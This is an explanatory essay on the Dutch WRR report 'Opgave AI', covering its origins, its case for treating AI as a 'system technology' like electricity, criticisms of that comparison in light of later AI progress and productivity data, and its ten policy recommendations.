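# The Dutch WRR report "Opgave AI" and the idea of AI as a system technology

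## Who wrote the report, and what had the government asked?

In November 2021 the Netherlands Scientific Council for Government Policy (*Wetenschappelijke Raad voor het Regeringsbeleid*, or WRR) advised the Dutch government to treat artificial intelligence as a "system technology". By this it meant a technology that changes society as it spreads through the whole economy, as the steam engine, electricity, the combustion engine and the computer did. *Opgave AI* (2021), a book of about 500 pages by Prins, Sheikh and colleagues, sets out the advice. *Opgave* means "task" or "assignment", and the subtitle translates as "the new system technology".

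The cabinet had asked how AI would affect public values, meaning the goods that citizens expect government to protect, such as safety, equal treatment, privacy and the rule of law. The council took up a broader question and compared AI to the steam engine, partly because of the kind of body it is.

### The council

The government set up the WRR provisionally in 1972, and Parliament made it permanent with a law of 30 June 1976, the *Instellingswet W.R.R.* (Staatsblad, 1976). The council's job is to supply scientifically grounded information about developments that may affect society in the long run, warn of contradictions and bottlenecks in good time, and set out alternative policies. The Crown appoints its five to eleven members for five years on the prime minister's nomination. The chair works full time and the others give at least two days a week. Government bodies must give the council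 the information it needs.

The prime minister nominates the WRR's members, so its independence depends on other safeguards. Since an amendment published in the Staatsblad, *Wet van 11 december 1997 tot wijziging van de Instellingswet W.R.R.* (1998), the WRR has drawn up its own work programme, though it must consult the prime minister first. The general law on advisory bodies also does not apply to it. According to Sheikh, Prins and Schrijvers in *Mission AI* (2023), the English edition of the report, the council decides the content of its own publications, and outside reviewers read all its work before publication.

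The council submits its reports to the government through the prime minister, who must then tell the council what the ministers concluded about them. The council can ask the ministers for a hearing on their findings. The 1976 law sets no deadline for these steps and does not oblige the cabinet to follow the advice.

### The request of June 2018

The state secretary for economic affairs submitted the request on the cabinet's behalf on 11 June 2018, according to *Brief van de Minister van Economische Zaken en Klimaat* (Blok, 2021), the minister's letter that later sent the finished report to parliament. The cabinet asked for (translated from the Dutch) "research across disciplines into the impact of AI on public values" because AI was coming into use in nearly every sector. Prins and colleagues report that the request mentioned features of AI itself, questions of control and liability, and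 older problems of digitalisation such as privacy, cybersecurity and the power of large technology companies. The cabinet also asked whether the government's existing instruments were good enough for AI.

The Eerste Kamer's *Brief van de Minister voor Rechtsbescherming* (2018) gives the cabinet's reasons for turning to the WRR. In this letter to the Dutch senate, Sander Dekker, then minister for legal protection, wrote that researchers had already studied the effects of AI, but that each study kept to one discipline and some to a single sector. The cabinet wanted someone to look at the legal, economic, ethical and technical sides of these effects together. It also hoped for a text that would help steer European and international discussions. The letter mentions a Utrecht University study of algorithms and fundamental rights, and a planned study of AI in schools that the WRR could use as a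 case.

The council accepted, and opened the project with a meeting on 2 October 2018. More than seventy people came from ministries, companies, universities and other advisory bodies, and the prime minister attended the first part. The WRR's *Verslag van de Hollands Spoor-bijeenkomst over Artificiële Intelligentie* (2018), its account of the day, also records the cabinet's hopes and worries. The cabinet hoped AI could help predict crimes and health risks, find unwanted material on social media and keep pupils from dropping out of school. It worried about discrimination, the steering of citizens' behaviour, and how far anyone could check and correct an AI system. Some ideas in the later report already appeared in the talks. Maarten de Rijke, a professor of AI in Amsterdam, complained that confusion about what AI is and can do kept people from discussing the questions that matter most to society,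 and "demystification" became the first of the report's five tasks.

One speaker at the meeting, the science journalist Bennie Mols, pointed out that the Netherlands still had no national AI strategy. State Secretary Mona Keijzer presented one, the Strategic Action Plan for AI, in October 2019. A Dutch court later banned System Risk Indication (SyRI), a government system for tracing fraud. In the childcare benefits scandal, the tax administration used algorithms to pick out supposedly fraudulent claims, which led to false accusations against thousands of parents. Sheikh and colleagues note that the scandal eventually brought down the third Rutte government. The request had named discrimination and uncorrectable systems as possible problems, and the Dutch state had cases of its own by the time the council answered.

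### The team and its method

The report represents the views of the whole council, which then had eight members, but six people prepared and wrote it. Corien Prins chaired the WRR and was the council member primarily responsible for the project. Haroon Sheikh's name comes first on the English edition, but it would be wrong to credit the report to Sheikh alone, because Sheikh and Erik Schrijvers were both project coordinators. Eline de Jong and Monique Steijns worked on it as staff members, and Mark Bovens joined as a second council member. Reijer Passchier belonged to the team during 2019 and part of 2020.

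Prins is a professor of law and information technology at Tilburg University and founded what is now the Tilburg Institute for Law, Technology, and Society. Prins has worked for three decades on how law should deal with digital technology, and currently studies judges' use of AI, among other subjects. Prins sat on the council from 2008 to 2013 and returned as chair in April 2017, as announced in the WRR's *Appointment of new chairman of Netherlands Scientific Council for Government Policy* (2016). The WRR reports that on 30 October 2026 the Council of Ministers approved Dirk Schoenmaker as the next chair, so Prins's term is ending or has just ended.

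Sheikh, a senior researcher at the WRR and a professor at VU University in Amsterdam, has a background in philosophy and geopolitics. He studies the intersection of new technology and international relations, and earlier headed Freedomlab, an Amsterdam think tank. Schrijvers trained in history and philosophy and had worked at the interior ministry on a study of government in the information society.

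For their material Prins and colleagues relied on academic literature, policy papers, discussion meetings and conversations with more than 170 outside experts. They visited NATO and the French government, and spoke several times with members of both houses of parliament. They also drew on five working papers:

- Mols compared the AI policies of different countries.
- Sjoerd Bakker and Pim Korsten of Freedomlab treated AI as a "general purpose technology", the economists' term for an invention with uses almost everywhere, and looked at it historically.
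- Researchers at TNO, the Dutch institute for applied research, described the technical ecosystem of AI in the Netherlands.
- The jurist Ernst Hirsch Ballin wrote on human rights as benchmarks for AI.
- Steijns, from the team itself, explored how civil society organisations could act as a counterweight.

The historical paper, which was closest to the report's main idea, thus came from the think tank that Sheikh used to run. It was hardly an outside check on the idea, though that doesn't make it wrong. Six outside readers did comment on drafts near the end, including the AI researcher Luc Steels, the media scholar José van Dijck and Koen Frenken, a professor of innovation studies.

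Many of the people consulted came from ministries, regulators, universities and technology companies. The list includes Kate Crawford of the AI Now Institute, researchers from Google Brain and IBM, two people from the campaign group Privacy First, Keijzer, and the employers' confederation. It includes no trade union or patients' organisation, although the report argues that such bodies need a stronger voice in decisions about AI.

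### What counts as AI

Prins and colleagues had to define AI before asking what it does to society, and they compare several definitions in their first chapter. If AI means any use of algorithms, it includes pocket calculators and cookbooks. If it means a full imitation of human intelligence, no AI existed in 2021 and the team had nothing to advise on. The common definition "machines imitating complex human skills" only restates the words "artificial intelligence". Definitions that name the skills are more useful. The computer scientist Nils Nilsson, for instance, spoke of technology that functions adequately and with foresight in its environment. But the team thought that an ordinary thermostat would meet Nilsson's definition, because it measures the room's temperature and switches the heating on or off to reach a target.

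The WRR chose the definition of AI from the High-Level Expert Group on AI, a panel that advised the European Commission. The group defined AI as systems that display intelligent behaviour by analysing their environment and acting, with some degree of autonomy, to achieve specific goals. According to a footnote, the group expanded this wording at the end of its own document, but the WRR kept the short version.

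"Opgave AI" uses a loose definition of AI for two reasons. First, people keep changing their minds about what counts as intelligent. In 1965 the Russian mathematician Alexander Kronrod called chess the fruit fly of intelligence, but once computers could beat grandmasters, people decided that chess was only calculation. The writer Pamela McCorduck calls this the "AI effect", and any fixed definition of intelligence will run into it. Second, many people in 2021 used "AI" to mean deep learning, the pattern-finding technique behind face recognition and the Go-playing program AlphaGo. A definition that narrow would have left out most of the AI in Dutch government offices, which was older and simpler but still raised serious questions.

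The second reason seems stronger to me, since advice to a government should cover what the government uses. The definition is logically weak. A thermostat also analyses its environment and acts on it for a goal, so only the word "intelligent" excludes it, and that is the word that needed defining. The team conceded that "some degree of autonomy" is vague, but judged that the definition still separates AI from digital technology in general. They also described all the AI of their day as "narrow", meaning limited to particular skills such as recognising speech or images.

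### Why the council declined to list the values

Before answering the cabinet, the council asked what kind of technology AI is. It argued that if AI is the same kind of technology as electricity and the combustion engine, no list can capture its effects. The council therefore chose not to answer with a list of the values at risk from AI and how each is threatened, although that would have been a direct answer and it considered such inventories valuable. Many similar lists already existed. One inventory that Prins and colleagues cite had counted more than 300 sets of ethical principles and guidelines for AI, most of them built around the same few terms, such as transparency, privacy and non-discrimination.

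Any list of values would be provisional, because society was only starting to use AI. It would also miss values specific to particular settings. An AI system in traffic affects road safety, one in a hospital affects health, and one in a government office affects the quality of decisions. AI could therefore affect any value that matters in a place where people can use it. The cabinet's request already included some of these values, since it named safety, health and sound decision-making alongside equal treatment and freedom of choice.

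Trains and cars predictably changed transport, but they also changed the layout of cities, because people no longer had to live near their work. Electrical appliances changed the position of women. Some forecasts were wrong. For example, people expected cars to make cities cleaner by ridding the streets of horse manure. Technologies can also change what a value means to people. The car made long journeys and new kinds of youth culture possible, and people's ideas of freedom and privacy changed as a result.

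The last objection was to the word "impact" in the request, which suggests that AI acts on a passive society from outside. Someone who thinks in those terms will look for damage and may overlook ways AI could serve a value better than current practice does. The council preferred the term "embedding" (*inbedding*) for the long process in which a technology and a society adapt to each other. Hirsch Ballin's working paper fits this approach because it examines how AI can help to realise human rights instead of checking AI practices against them one by one.

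This is a good case against believing that a list of values is complete, or that AI is under control once every item has been ticked off. It is a weaker case against having a list at all, because provisional lists can be revised, and a regulator or a court needs named values to test a system against. The council partly concedes this, since it says in its own summary that AI will affect safety and health, autonomy and freedom, civil rights and the rule of law, justice and inclusion. But it chose to organise its advice around five tasks for society instead: correcting false ideas about AI, making it work in its setting, involving the people it affects, regulating it, and finding a position among other countries. This makes the advice broader, but a minister who wanted to know which values were in most danger, and where, would have to search several hundred pages for the answer.

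### Publication

Prins and the council's secretary, Frans Brom, sent the report to Prime Minister Mark Rutte with a letter dated 5 November 2021 that invoked the founding law and asked for the ministers' findings. The WRR published the report on 11 November. It drew a good deal of press attention, according to *AI is here to stay, but how can we avoid undesirable consequences?*, an article in Delta, the magazine of Delft University of Technology. On 8 December the economic affairs minister, Stef Blok, forwarded the report to the House of Representatives. He left the substantive reply to the next cabinet, citing the report's size, the complexity of the tasks and the number of recommendations. That cabinet sent its response, the Tweede Kamer's *Brief van de Minister van Economische Zaken* (2022), on 7 October 2022.

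The academic publisher Springer later published an English version, which is free to download. The council announced it on 31 January 2023 in the WRR's *Artificial Intelligence is the new system technology* (2023). Sheikh and colleagues adapted the text for foreign readers. They replaced some of the Dutch companies used as examples with Siemens, Airbus and Spotify, and removed the passage quoting the government's request from the discussion of public values. They did not update the text, so the book, though dated 2023, describes AI as it stood in 2021, a year before the release of ChatGPT.

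## What is a "system technology", and does the comparison with electricity hold?

Comparisons between AI and electricity were common by 2021. The AI researcher Andrew Ng had made one, and so had Google's chief executive Sundar Pichai, who also compared AI to fire. At the launch of the Dutch AI strategy in October 2019, one participant ranked AI with electricity and the combustion engine. Prins and colleagues noticed that hardly anyone had worked out the comparison in detail, and tried to do so in the third chapter of *Opgave AI*. They took a concept from economics, renamed it "system technology" and broadened its meaning. They then searched the history of older technologies for broad patterns, while warning that history does not simply repeat itself.

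### The economists' three criteria

Timothy Bresnahan and Manuel Trajtenberg introduced the concept of a "general purpose technology" in 1992. A lawnmower or a toaster has one job, while a general purpose technology has countless uses and can therefore change a whole economy. Prins and colleagues report three criteria:

- **Pervasiveness:** the technology spreads through many sectors, production processes and products.
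- **Technical improvement:** it has great potential to get better, so its costs keep falling and its efficiency keeps rising.
- **Complementary innovation:** it leads to further inventions, which raise productivity across the economy.

Electricity shows why the further inventions matter. Households were slow to adopt it, partly because candles and gas lamps were simpler ways to make light. Demand grew once manufacturers offered electric irons and other appliances.

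The WRR concluded that AI meets all three criteria, but its evidence was uneven. It judged that AI was becoming pervasive, citing uses in industry, farming, government, entertainment, finance and medicine. As evidence of technical improvement, it cited Moore's law (the observation that computing power doubles about every two years), better techniques and recent milestones.

The evidence was weakest on productivity. Prins and colleagues had some examples of gains but admitted that it was too early to demonstrate higher productivity convincingly. They relied instead on forecasts from Accenture, PwC, McKinsey and Deloitte, which all expected large gains within a decade. These firms sell advice on adopting new technology, so their forecasts are a poor substitute for evidence. Prins and colleagues nevertheless concluded on the next page that AI has all three properties.

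The conclusion looks safer now, at least if we consider the inventions separately from productivity. In *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, four US Federal Reserve economists (Carollo, Crane and colleagues, 2026) use almost the same criteria, but they treat productivity growth as a contribution that a general purpose technology makes over many years. They judge that AI appears to qualify, and mention coding assistants and search tools as examples of related products. They also find that most firms use AI lightly or not at all.

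### Why the council wanted its own term

The council called AI a "system technology" instead of using the existing term "general purpose technology" partly because economists mostly use the existing term to study growth. They argue about how to measure a technology's contribution to growth when so many other things affect it. The council cared more about qualitative changes in how society works. A focus on growth would also have been a poor fit for the cabinet's question, which was about public values.

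Prins and colleagues also wanted to stay out of a dispute over dates. Carlota Perez, who studies innovation, distinguishes five technological revolutions since the late eighteenth century. Other writers count three or four industrial revolutions, or two "machine ages". Many of them give each period a precise beginning and end, which Prins and colleagues didn't need because they weren't measuring growth.

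The council used the word "system" in two senses. First, a system technology consists of linked parts. Electricity works with generators, cables and batteries, and AI works with data and hardware. Second, a system technology changes the systems of society, such as how people work, travel and govern, and these changes take adjustment, practice and negotiation.

The new term suits the council's purpose, but it is harder to test. Statisticians can look for higher productivity and fail to find it, but it is much less clear what would show that AI had *not* changed society's systems enough to deserve the name. The council also kept the economists' three criteria as its test, even though wide use and deep social change don't always go together. Prins and colleagues themselves say that the printing press and the steamship changed society radically while doing only a few kinds of work. So showing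 that AI has many uses is not enough to show that it will transform society, and the council needed its historical analysis to support that claim.

### More like electricity than like the engine

Prins and colleagues consider electricity, one of the four older system technologies, a closer match for AI than the steam engine or the combustion engine.

AI resembles electricity more than the combustion engine in two ways. First, AI is intangible. People can touch an engine, but they encounter electricity only through products such as lamps, radios and toasters. They likewise encounter AI inside a product or service, such as a watch or a thermostat. Second, the makers of the combustion engine knew from the start what they wanted it for, and commercial motives played a part early on, whereas researchers developed electricity, and later AI, out of curiosity for a long time without foreseeing the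 profitable uses.

Both similarities are real but of limited use, because a government can't predict from them how quickly AI will spread or whom it will harm. The more useful parallel comes later in the chapter, where "Opgave AI" describes how factory owners had to reorganise their buildings and working methods around the new cables before they could benefit from electricity. It took years before electricity made the economy more productive on balance.

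The council also names several differences between AI and the older technologies:

- **The role of government.** The steam engine appeared in a Britain whose government mostly left the economy alone, and the car spread in a period of active economic policy. AI arrived when many people resisted strong government direction. The American defence agency DARPA paid for much early AI research, but the research stayed fundamental, and military uses made up only a small part of what AI could do.
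- **An organised public.** Factory workers in the Industrial Revolution were too busy meeting their basic needs to have much say. Citizens, researchers, campaign groups and the media can now intervene early. People are also less willing to bear the costs of new technology, and expect a larger share of the gains.
- **Globalisation.** Companies can sell AI far beyond their home country, and trade treaties, human rights law and international standards bodies already exist.
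- **Technology that acts on technology.** A driver presses a brake pedal, and the brake acts on the wheels. A self-driving car can decide to brake without a driver. In the case of some speeding fines, a camera photographs a car, establishes the offence and has the fine sent to the owner, with nobody in between.

The first three differences concern the society adopting AI, and they mostly suggest that embedding could go better this time, or at least involve more people. The last concerns the technology itself. Prins and colleagues saw that it raises questions about human control and responsibility, but they treated AI as a system technology with this feature and did not ask whether the feature might mean AI is not a system technology.

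### Four lessons from the older technologies

From this history the council draws four general lessons, before it turns to the five tasks that organise its advice.

Embedding a technology in society takes decades. Shops scanned the first barcodes in the mid-1970s, but companies throughout the supply chain needed another thirty years to adapt their technology, organisation and working methods. On this basis, the council criticised optimists in the AI debate at the time for underestimating how hard this is, and sceptics for dismissing AI altogether because results were slow.

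The effects of a system technology are also unpredictable. Cars were supposed to clean up cities but brought their own pollution, and Thomas Edison built the gramophone as a kind of dictation machine for business, not for entertainment. Prins and colleagues therefore advise great caution about confident scenarios and extending past trends in a straight line. That is sensible, but it also applies to the council's own estimate of "decades", which is extrapolated from the past.

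The third lesson is that a system technology may affect any public value, so the council did not give the cabinet a list of values. The legal historian Sarah Seo, whose work the team cites, showed that the car, a symbol of freedom, also greatly extended police power over people's private lives. A list drawn up when cars were new would probably have missed this.

Lastly, rules can help a technology succeed. Periodic inspections, seat belts, compulsory insurance and driving tests made cars safer, and the council argues that driving would probably have been less popular without them. It grants that governments can also use rules to stop a technology, as with the military use of nuclear technology. The history of the car shows that a heavily regulated technology can become enormously popular, but not that the rules caused the popularity, because the chapter has no comparison with a country that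 left cars unregulated. Even if rules help in general, a particular rule for AI could still be bad.

### Few cases, and all of them successes

Other Dutch advisers have adopted the WRR's term "system technology". The Social and Economic Council (SER, 2025), for example, uses it in a section heading in its advice on AI and work. There seems to be little published criticism of the WRR's framing, so the objections below come mostly from the details of the report itself and from a wider debate about what kind of technology AI is.

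The council chose only four cases, all of which had already transformed society. With no failures in the sample, it was bound to find that technologies of this kind eventually become part of society. Prins and colleagues do discuss technologies with a more mixed history, such as nuclear power and genetically modified crops, which the United States embraced and Europe kept out, but only as side examples. If the council had given them equal weight, it might have added a fifth lesson, that societies sometimes reject a technology.

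The choice of cases also depends on disputed criteria. One author counted 28 technologies that scholars have labelled "general purpose", and some lists go back to bronze and the domestication of animals. The WRR defends its choice of the steam engine, electricity, the combustion engine and information technology by saying that scholars agree most on these four. That is a fair defence, but readers still cannot tell whether the other 24 followed the same patterns.

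Many of the chapter's best examples, such as barcodes, tractors, margarine, refrigerators and watered-down milk, come from outside the four system technologies. If people also had exaggerated fears about margarine, and it later needed inspectors, these patterns may apply to new technology in general. The lessons could still be true, but the category of "system technologies" would explain less than the report suggests.

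It is also unclear why AI counts as a fifth technology. AI runs on computers, which are already on the list, and the chapter says little about why it isn't a later stage of computing. The linguist Emily Bender (2026) makes a more basic objection in *Artificial Intelligence*, arguing that the term has never referred to a coherent set of technologies. People apply it to programs that predict the shapes of proteins, recommend products, match photographs of faces and generate text, and Bender thinks that grouping them together is partly a marketing device. If she is right, "AI", like "machinery", covers too many different things to be compared with electricity as a single technology.

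Bender's objection is fairly strong against the WRR's loose definition, since the council deliberately included older and simpler software along with deep learning. It is weaker against the comparison with electricity. Electric light, the electric iron and the electric motor were different inventions too, but discussing them together is still useful because they depended on the same supply of current. Similarly, large general models now do many of the jobs on Bender's list, such as translation and transcription. The comparison may fit those models better than it fitted the mix of systems the council considered in 2021.

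### Can a technology that does research belong to the class?

The WRR discussed machines that act without a person. By late 2026 researchers were also studying how far AI speeds up the development of its own successors. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, had access to internal data at the AI company Anthropic. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimated that the company's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. According to Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, METR would not have been surprised by any figure between 1.3 and 3 times the historical rate, and it guessed that AI caused perhaps 80% of the speed-up. Outsiders can't fully check these estimates, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

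Earlier technologies helped produce their successors. Engineers have long used computers to design better computers, for example. But the engineers did the research, so the speed of progress depended on how many of them there were and how fast they could think. If AI takes over the research, that limit may disappear. Lifland and colleagues expect that by some point in 2027 a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the world's best human researchers working without AI. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, calculates that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year.

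The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan disagrees. He and Sayash Kapoor wrote the best-known case for treating AI like earlier inventions, *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), in which even electricity and the internet count as "normal". In a later note on the speed-up at Anthropic, Narayanan argues that handing tasks to AI is not the same as making faster progress. Many software teams now have AI write nearly all their code, yet they release software only moderately faster and still need people. He expects humans to remain a bottleneck because they will keep the work that is hard to specify as a task.

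Critics of the "normal technology" view say that it relies on the wrong precedents. *AI is Not Normal Technology*, an essay on the website GreaterWrong, argues that gradual early effects do not prove that AI is continuous with past technologies. *Is AI as normal technology a misnomer*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that people turned to brain work when machines replaced muscle power, but that it isn't obvious what they would turn to if machines replaced brain work too.

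Narayanan's position is compatible with this worry. He writes that a fully closed loop, in which AI improves itself without people, could break the balance of human control, and that governments would do better to regulate such a loop than to limit computing power. Both sides accept that the loop would be new, but disagree about how close it is. The WRR's comparison works well for AI as something organisations use, but the four older technologies are a much weaker guide to AI that does research, and the 2021 chapter contains no lesson for that case.

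### The speed of capability and the speed of embedding

The council's forecast was about embedding. Prins and colleagues accepted that technologies may now spread around the world faster than before, but argued that making them work in practice and winning people's trust depends on social processes that have not necessarily sped up. The WRR (2023) repeated in a short animation that the transition would take place "during the coming decades". Narayanan's slides on *AI as Normal Technology* give almost the same timescale, "Over decades", for AI's transformative effects.

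Capabilities have risen much faster than that. METR measures a model's "time horizon", the length of task, in hours of skilled human work, that the model completes half the time. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) found that the horizon on mostly software tasks doubles about every 3.6 months. It was about an hour in March 2025, and by November 2026 the best public models reached up to 27 hours on a new and harder set of tasks. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed METR's data and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, although the horizons were much less certain.

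Test results still overstate what AI does in a workplace. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares forecasts with figures that OpenAI and Google published about their own use of AI. At an 80% success rate, the task lengths projected from benchmarks were 33 times OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times Google's. Models are also weaker where success is hard to check. When METR asked models to design new evaluations, its staff judged none of the designs useful (Newsroom America, *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks*, 2026).

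The effect on the wider economy is smaller still. Jason Furman, a Harvard economist who once chaired the US president's Council of Economic Advisers, estimates that building data centres has raised American GDP by about 0.3%, or 0.6% together with the stock market boom. These are effects of spending, and are little evidence of whether AI helps people produce more. In *The AI Boom's Two Engines*, Furman (2026) believes a small productivity gain has begun, but calls the signs "debatable and not large". He told Feng (2026), in *AI真的提高了生产力了吗* ("Has AI really raised productivity?"), that perhaps a tenth of firms had worked out how to use AI and gained a lot from it. He said most had not yet adopted it on any scale, and some had become less productive because they had hired people to work out how to use it.

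This is close to what the WRR described for electricity. Economists call the pattern a J-curve, because productivity first dips while firms pay to reorganise and climbs later. Some think the climb has started, and Ma (2026), in *One of Stanford's original AI gurus says productivity liftoff has begun*, reports one such view, based on a strong 2025. But CSIS's *America's Unproven Productivity Boom, and the Cost of Misreading the Data* gives a reason to doubt it. American output per hour grew by roughly 2.5% in the year to early 2026, but a broader measure of productivity grew by only 0.07%. The broader measure allows for capital as well as labour and removes the effect of working existing staff and machines harder. Carollo and colleagues also think the recent improvement probably has causes older than generative AI.

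AI can progress rapidly in the laboratory while productivity figures remain weak. *The AI Buildout and the Economy* (Soto, Thieu and Allen, 2026) describes the usual order for general purpose technologies: better and cheaper technology comes first, then wide adoption and investment, and only then a measurable effect on productivity and jobs. The evidence so far fits the council's forecast, but it would also fit a technology that never delivers the expected gains, because both look the same in the early years. The productivity figures therefore can't yet confirm the comparison with electricity.

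The difference in speed also creates a problem that factory owners faced less. An owner who rebuilt a factory around electric motors could expect them to do much the same job ten years later. If METR's trend continues, an organisation that spends two years fitting an AI model into its work will find that the newest models can handle tasks about a hundred times as long as when it began. Society may still need decades to adapt, as the council expected, but the technology will change faster than the organisations using it.

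## What did the report tell the government to do?

The council turned its reading of history into a programme for the Dutch government. It set out five tasks, and for each it posed a question, described a change of approach and made two recommendations. The questions and changes of approach are as follows (translated from the Dutch):

| Task | Question | Change of approach |
|---|---|---|
| Demystification | What are we talking about? | From image to understanding |
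| Contextualisation | How will it work? | From technology to application |
| Engagement | Who should be involved? | From monologue to dialogue |
| Regulation | What frameworks are needed? | From reaction to direction |
| Positioning | How do we relate to other countries? | From nation to network |

The WRR expected some of this to happen without the government. Companies would have to work out for themselves how to use AI well, and people would lose some of their illusions about it through experience. The ten recommendations cover the areas where the WRR thought the government had to take extra initiative.

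### Demystification

In the late 1880s Thomas Edison tried to frighten Americans away from alternating current, which his rival George Westinghouse was selling. He experimented on a dog to show that the current could kill, and campaigned for its use in the electric chair. In 1889 a magazine combined "electro" and "execution" into "electrocution". Prins and colleagues conclude from such episodes that words and spectacle can shape opinion of a technology more than arguments do. People reject a useful technology if they fear it too much, or use it carelessly and end up disappointed if they hope for too much from it.

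The council saw both errors in the Dutch government. Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, the cabinet announced an app as an important part of its response before asking what doctors and local health services needed. None of the apps presented at the public "appathon" met the requirements. But after SyRI and the benefits scandal, the government grew afraid of algorithms in general.

The council therefore recommended that the government make learning about AI an explicit aim of its work. Ministries and agencies should hire and train people who understand the technology, keep proper records, and sign contracts that guarantee them access to their suppliers' data and algorithms. They should start with small projects, evaluate them often and expand the ones that work, instead of ordering large IT systems with a fixed delivery date. They should also leave room for mistakes within limits set by public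 values, which is sensible advice for a program that sorts complaints about litter but vague for an official who handles benefits.

The council's second recommendation was that the public should acquire "AI wisdom", a practical sense of what AI can and can't do. It proposed algorithm registers as a first step. Amsterdam already had one, which listed programs for checking parked cars, handling reports about public spaces, tracing illegal holiday lets and monitoring crowds. It also described the data the city had used and the risks it had considered. Prins and colleagues warned that a register is of little use unless people discuss what is in it and officials respond to the problems they find, so they wanted compulsory periodic evaluations. They also asked the government to be careful about the language it used. Officials had at first named SyRI "Black Box", which suggested that people couldn't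 check how it worked.

### Contextualisation

Cars need roads, and the American government helped provide them through laws passed in 1916 and 1921. The philosopher Luciano Floridi uses the word "enveloping" for adapting a technology's surroundings so that it works better. Prins and colleagues argue that, just as people had to make the landscape passable for cars, they will have to make it readable for AI, for instance with clearer road markings for self-driving vehicles.

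No government can support AI in every field, so the council's third recommendation was to choose a Dutch "AI identity", a set of fields in which the country most wants to develop and use AI, and to find out what technical changes each field needs. The government could then support those fields through its own purchasing. The council suggested farming, infrastructure and logistics, where the Dutch economy is traditionally strong, and health care and public administration, where the state has a special responsibility. But it left the decision to the cabinet. Choosing all of these fields would hardly narrow the focus, because they cover so much of the country, and the difficult part is telling a sector it has been left out.

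In its fourth recommendation, the council proposed a system of training and certification, with a kind of "AI licence" for people who operate AI or are responsible for its use. Other people who come into contact with AI would not need one. The Dutch police's Crime Anticipation System, which predicts where crime is likely, shows why training matters. It sometimes sent officers to prevent car theft in parks, where cars may not drive, because it had linked car theft to gatherings of people. An officer with common sense would ignore that advice. But people who find that an algorithm is usually right become less inclined to question it, especially when they are busy, so requiring a human to take the final decision may not protect anyone.

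### Engagement

Pedestrians once had a much stronger claim to the street. During the 1930s the car lobby persuaded the public that roads were mainly for cars. Schools taught children to watch out when crossing, and governments made it an offence to cross diagonally. In the 1970s the Dutch government gave some of this space back by introducing the *woonerf*, a residential zone where pedestrians have priority. Prins and colleagues see a pattern in which a new technology initially widens existing differences in power, because large companies and governments are usually the first to use it. This continues until the people who lose by it organise themselves.

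In 2021, the council thought that technical specialists were having most of the discussion about AI among themselves. Its fifth recommendation was to help civil society organisations take part. Groups that represent workers, patients, teachers, people in poverty and people who face discrimination often knew too little about AI, and the government could support them with subsidies, training and partnerships. Works councils could also make better use of the rights they already had. However, an organisation that depends on government subsidies may find it harder to oppose the government's own algorithms.

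The sixth of the ten recommendations was to improve feedback between the developers of a system, the organisations that use it and the people it affects. An employer who rejects someone because of an automated personality test never learns whether that person would have done the job well, so nobody finds out that the test is bad. In the benefits scandal, the accused parents knew that the accusations were false long before the tax administration accepted this. The council wanted a compulsory standard for feedback in municipalities, in executive agencies and wherever decisions have serious consequences for citizens.

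### Regulation

Lawmakers face the Collingridge dilemma. When a technology is new, they know too little about its effects to write good rules. Once they know more, companies and habits are too established to change easily. In the nineteenth century, for example, British law required someone with a red flag to walk in front of a motor vehicle, which removed the advantage of driving. Makers of electrical equipment, by contrast, had grown so powerful by 1903 that Germany's AEG and America's General Electric agreed to divide the world market between them.

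The council recommended drawing up a broad legislative agenda and linking the regulation of AI to a wider debate about how the Netherlands should arrange its "digital living environment". It thought that lawmakers in 2021 were mostly reacting to separate, urgent problems, such as bias, opaque decisions and algorithms for tracing fraud. Earlier legislators had to decide whether to run electricity cables above or below ground, and how to weigh new roads against nature. The council thought similar decisions about digital life would eventually matter more than rules on the transparency of a particular algorithm.

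The eighth recommendation in "Opgave AI" is to legislate on three subjects: the growth of surveillance and data collection, the public sector's dependence on technology companies, and the concentration of power in a few of them. The report warns that if the government waits too long, these developments might become almost impossible to reverse. The warning is plausible, but the recommendation does not specify what the laws should contain, because the council decided not to rank the values at stake.

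### Positioning

The council thought it misleading to describe a new technology as a race between countries, as politicians often do. One of its examples is the American satellite industry. Fearing Chinese espionage, Congress restricted launches on Chinese rockets from 1989 and tightened export controls in 1999. Foreign firms came to see American suppliers as unreliable and built alternatives, and the American share of the market for satellite components fell from 90% in 1995 to 56% in 1999. These figures are weaker evidence than they look, because most of the fall had already happened by the time of the strictest law, in 1999.

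The ninth recommendation was to strengthen the Dutch economy through "AI diplomacy", meaning international cooperation, especially within the European Union. This cooperation would cover basic research, shared services such as the European data project Gaia-X, and technical standards. The council stressed standards because they strongly affect which countries' companies can compete, and because governments increasingly use them for geopolitical ends.

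The tenth recommendation was to build up defences against "information war" and the export of "digital dictatorship". Opgave AI describes how Chinese companies sell surveillance systems abroad and Russian suppliers sell a device that lets security services copy internet traffic. Western firms take part in the trade too. According to an Amnesty International report cited in Opgave AI, the Dutch company Noldus supplied China's Ministry of Public Security with software that analyses facial expressions. As a quick first step, the council advised the government to cover these threats in its annual cybersecurity assessment.

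### A coordination centre instead of a ministry

Almost every ministry would have helped carry out this programme. The council's final recommendation was to build a "policy infrastructure", starting with an AI coordination centre. Policy departments, regulators and executive agencies would meet there regularly to learn from one another. The centre would also identify risks and opportunities and help draw up the legislative agenda. A committee of ministers would give it political backing by dealing with major digital questions that concern several ministries.

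The council considered it too early for a separate ministry or a dedicated AI regulator, largely because it saw AI as a system technology. It argued that officials at one or a few ministries cannot oversee something used everywhere. Electricity needs a few common rules, on voltage and cabling for example, but most of the rules concern particular products, from escalators to toothbrushes, and inspectors need to know the field in which people use them. Experience with AI was also still limited. The council expected that what the centre learned could later be used to prepare policy, and perhaps to make it and carry it out.

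"Opgave AI" did not reject supervision. The European Commission had already proposed an AI regulation that would oblige every member state to appoint at least one supervisory authority, and the council accepted that the Netherlands would have to comply. The council itself proposed only a centre that could bring officials together but not overrule them, so the centre's influence would depend almost entirely on the ministers.

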